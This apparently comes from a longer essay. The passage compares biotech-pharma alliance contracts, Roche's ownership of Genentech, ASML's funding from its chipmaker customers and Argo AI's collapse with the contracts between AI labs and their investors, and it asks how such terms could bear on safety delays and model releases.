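A firm might be short of money because its research is weak, which would also explain why it gets bad terms. *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) partly avoids this problem by comparing alliances signed at different times, because investors' demand for biotechnology shares rises and falls for reasons that often have little to do with any one firm's drugs.

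In a study of 200 agreements signed between 1980 and 1995, those signed when outside equity was scarce were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control. Sytch and Bubenzer list the rights involved: managing clinical trials, manufacturing before and after approval, choosing which markets to sell in, and marketing exclusively.

The agreements signed in lean periods were also significantly less successful. According to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, they were less likely to lead to a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The earlier version by Lerner and Tsai attributed the poor results to agreements that both were signed in a lean period and gave the partner most of the control. This fits the model, since a small firm with other options would probably have refused such terms.

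However, in a 2011 master's thesis, *The effects of licensing and equity financing cycles on pharmaceutical development*, Alspaugh found that drugs licensed when companies were raising the least equity advanced more often from phase 2 to phase 3 clinical trials. One explanation is that large drug companies can pick the best products when small firms have no other source of funding.

Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman (2017), in *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?*, tested whether firms license out their weaker drugs and keep the better ones. Among drugs that biotechnology firms licensed from others during the first phase of trials, 23% reached the market, compared with 21% of those developed in-house. For drugs licensed during the second phase, the figures were 29% and 30%. They argued that a firm may license even its "crown jewels" if it needs the money to survive.

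Alspaugh followed drugs through a single step, while Lerner and colleagues looked at whole alliances and who controlled them. The evidence that small firms lose control when money is scarce is therefore stronger than the evidence that scarce money harms the product.

Control also changed hands again when conditions improved. Lerner and colleagues found that firms were disproportionately likely to renegotiate agreements signed in lean periods if the stock market recovered. If the original terms had been the best way to run the project, a better stock market would have given the firms little reason to change them. Some renegotiation is normal, though. In another sample of alliances, described by Sytch and Bubenzer, about 44% changed their governance over time.

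OpenAI's contract with Microsoft followed much the same pattern. OpenAI accepted exclusivity and a veto in 2019, when it had few other sources of money, and renegotiated once SoftBank, Oracle and Amazon offered funds or computers. But it had to make concessions, and by 2026 Microsoft also had its own reasons to agree. If the pattern holds, Anthropic's listing should lead it to seek better terms too, but its suppliers have already committed money to chips and buildings based on the existing terms.

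### A right to walk away, with a price

Drug companies also worry that researchers will take their money and work on something else. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) studied how 584 biotechnology agreements dealt with this. When the two sides could name a lead drug candidate, the contract could list the experiments to run. When they couldn't, the contract typically let the funder end it at any time without giving a reason, and take broader rights to the research than if the contract had continued.

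A funder that gets broader rights by ending a project might end a good one just to get them. In one model, the contract prevents this by setting different payments for ending and continuing, so that the funder gains from ending the agreement only if the researchers have neglected the project.

An AI lab and its investor also cannot specify what next year's model will be able to do, so they could use the same method for safety delays. If a lab had to pay $100 million to withhold a promised model, it would do so to avoid a serious danger but probably not to gain a few weeks' advantage for its own service. The amount would be hard to choose, because a fee high enough to prevent abuse could also discourage a justified delay.

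### Why drug companies are a different kind of investor

A drug can take more than 15 years to get from the laboratory to the market, according to Sytch and Bubenzer, and on average only one in 10,000 compounds screened is approved. A three-month delay matters little on that timescale, but it matters much more to an AI lab whose rival may release a better model in the meantime.

Drug companies also tend to be more cautious than the small firms they fund. *When David Surrenders the Sling*, a 2025 editorial by someone who has negotiated such partnerships, argues that the small firm wants to create value quickly while the large one wants to reduce risk. The contracts are consistent with this. For each of the other 24 control rights, at least 86% of the alliances that gave it to the funder also let the funder shelve a project. A biotechnology firm therefore has reason to fear that its partner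 will never release its drug, whereas a cautious AI lab may fear that its partner will release a model too soon.

The FDA reduces the danger to the public in either case, because nobody can sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. The two companies can bargain over who runs the trials, but the FDA decides whether the drug is safe enough to sell. AI labs face no comparable approval process, so their contracts with investors have more influence over what reaches the public.

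Large labs can also negotiate with several rich investors at once, which ALZA could not. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, a 2026 bargaining experiment, participants who played entrepreneurs could raise money from two investors, who together had twice the most an entrepreneur could raise. Asking for more money meant giving up more equity, but entrepreneurs still expected to profit most by asking for the maximum and making the investors compete. Fulghieri and Sevilir (2009) suggest why such investors compete. In their model, funding a start-up helps a company get ahead of its rivals, so it is most valuable where competition is intense.

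### Genentech under a majority owner

Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, needed money in 1990 after its main heart drug sold less than it had hoped. Roche, a Swiss drug company, paid $2.1 billion for 60% of Genentech and an option to buy the rest at set prices that rose over time. Sytch and Bubenzer use the purchase as an example of a drug company trying to keep rivals away from a biotechnology firm's skills. In 1995 Roche also obtained the exclusive right to market Genentech's products outside the United States.

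Genentech nevertheless kept its own managers and largely chose its own research. In 1995, when Roche was already its majority owner, it bought more than half of the commercial interest in an antibody developed by a smaller firm, Idec. Neuberger and colleagues report that Genentech invested less than $60 million in total and that the drug, Rituxan, had worldwide sales of about $5 billion by 2008.

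Roche used its option to buy the rest of Genentech in 1999, then sold some of the shares back to the public within weeks and signed a new governance agreement with the company. Roche later held only three of the seven board seats despite owning most of the shares, although it could claim a proportionate number at any time. It kept an option to sell Genentech's new drugs abroad, for which it would pay royalties and a share of the development costs.

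The most useful protection was that if Roche tried to buy the whole company again, it would need the approval of most of the other shareholders or have to pay a price based on valuations by two investment banks. In July 2008 Roche offered $89 a share. A committee of Genentech's independent directors rejected this as too low, and in March 2009 the two sides agreed on $95. The deal totaled $46.8 billion, about $3 billion more than the first offer.

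This term protected the other shareholders' money but could not keep Genentech independent. Genentech's research freedom before the 2009 buyout depended mainly on Roche's restraint, since Roche could have taken a majority of the board. Roche had good reason to be careful because many of Genentech's scientists could easily find work elsewhere. Even after the buyout, Roche kept Genentech's research and early development as a separate unit.

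Amazon and Google could not take over Anthropic's board in this way, because their shares have no ordinary voting rights. They also compete with each other, whereas Genentech had a single dominant partner. Amazon paid slightly more for about 5% of OpenAI than the $46.8 billion Roche paid for the 44% of Genentech it didn't own.

### ASML and its three rival customers

ASML, the chip-equipment maker that invested in Mistral in 2025, raised money from its own customers in 2012. It invited the biggest ones to share the cost of two expensive projects it wanted to speed up. One was for machines that print finer circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the other was for machines that handle larger silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips.

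| Customer | Stake | Price of the shares | Research money over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |

The three chipmakers could vote their shares only in unusual circumstances, and ASML announced that the results of the research they funded would be available to every chipmaker without restriction. ASML also passed the money from the share sale on to its other shareholders, so the programme funded its work only through the research contributions. This limited ASML's dependence on the investors.

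Intel had contributed the most money, but the promise of open access allowed TSMC and Samsung to make chips with EUV machines by 2019. Intel did not do so in large volumes until 2023. If Intel had bought exclusive rights in 2012, it could have kept its competitors waiting for a technology that it wasn't yet using itself.

ASML could also stop a project that an investor had paid for. About two-thirds of the research money Intel committed to ASML was for larger wafers, but ASML paused that work in late 2013. This is weak evidence that ASML could have defied its investors, because chipmakers had become less interested in larger wafers by then.

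ASML had several advantages that AI labs lack. No other company made EUV machines, so a dissatisfied customer had no alternative supplier. Its customers didn't build such machines themselves, whereas Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models that compete with those of the labs they fund. And ASML took about seven years to get EUV into large-scale production, so no customer cared much about receiving a result a week early, as cloud companies do when a new model comes out.

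Open access could be harmful if the product were dangerous. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, which would have been difficult if it had promised to serve every customer equally. ASML made such a promise, but the Dutch government has not allowed it to export EUV machines to China.

### Argo AI and two partners who changed their minds

Argo AI started in Pittsburgh in 2016 to build software for self-driving cars. In February 2017 Ford promised to invest $1 billion over five years. Volkswagen agreed in 2019 to add $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which it valued at $1.6 billion. When the deal closed in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen held equal stakes and together owned most of the company.

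Having two investors did not protect Argo, because both were carmakers that wanted the same product for the same reason, and both lost confidence in it at about the same time. In October 2022 Ford announced that Argo had failed to attract new investors and would close. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to simpler driver-assistance systems. Volkswagen also stopped investing, and both companies offered jobs to some of Argo's roughly 2,000 employees.

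Argo needed a funding commitment that would continue after its partners lost interest. Ford's five-year commitment had ended by early 2022, and no known term of the later deal obliged either carmaker to keep Argo going. Suppose Argo had spent $600 million a year, and each partner had agreed to pay half of that for a year after giving notice. Argo would have had 12 months to find another investor, sell its technology or shrink to a size it could afford. The partners would probably have asked for something in return, such as cheaper licences.

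Volkswagen and Ford expected Argo to succeed faster than it did. Impatient partners can push a company to show results before its product is safe, although there is no sign that Argo closed because it was too cautious.

Large AI labs are less vulnerable than Argo was to investors changing their minds. Argo had almost no sales, whereas Anthropic has large revenues and reserves, and the long-term promises in its contracts are mostly ones it made to its suppliers. A smaller lab that depends on one or two investors would be closer to Argo's position, particularly if they paid in stages and could delay the payments.

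When Argo closed, its test cars came off the road. But if an AI lab closed while an investor held a long licence and a copy of its models, the investor could keep selling them, even though the people who understood their weaknesses and updated their safeguards might have left.
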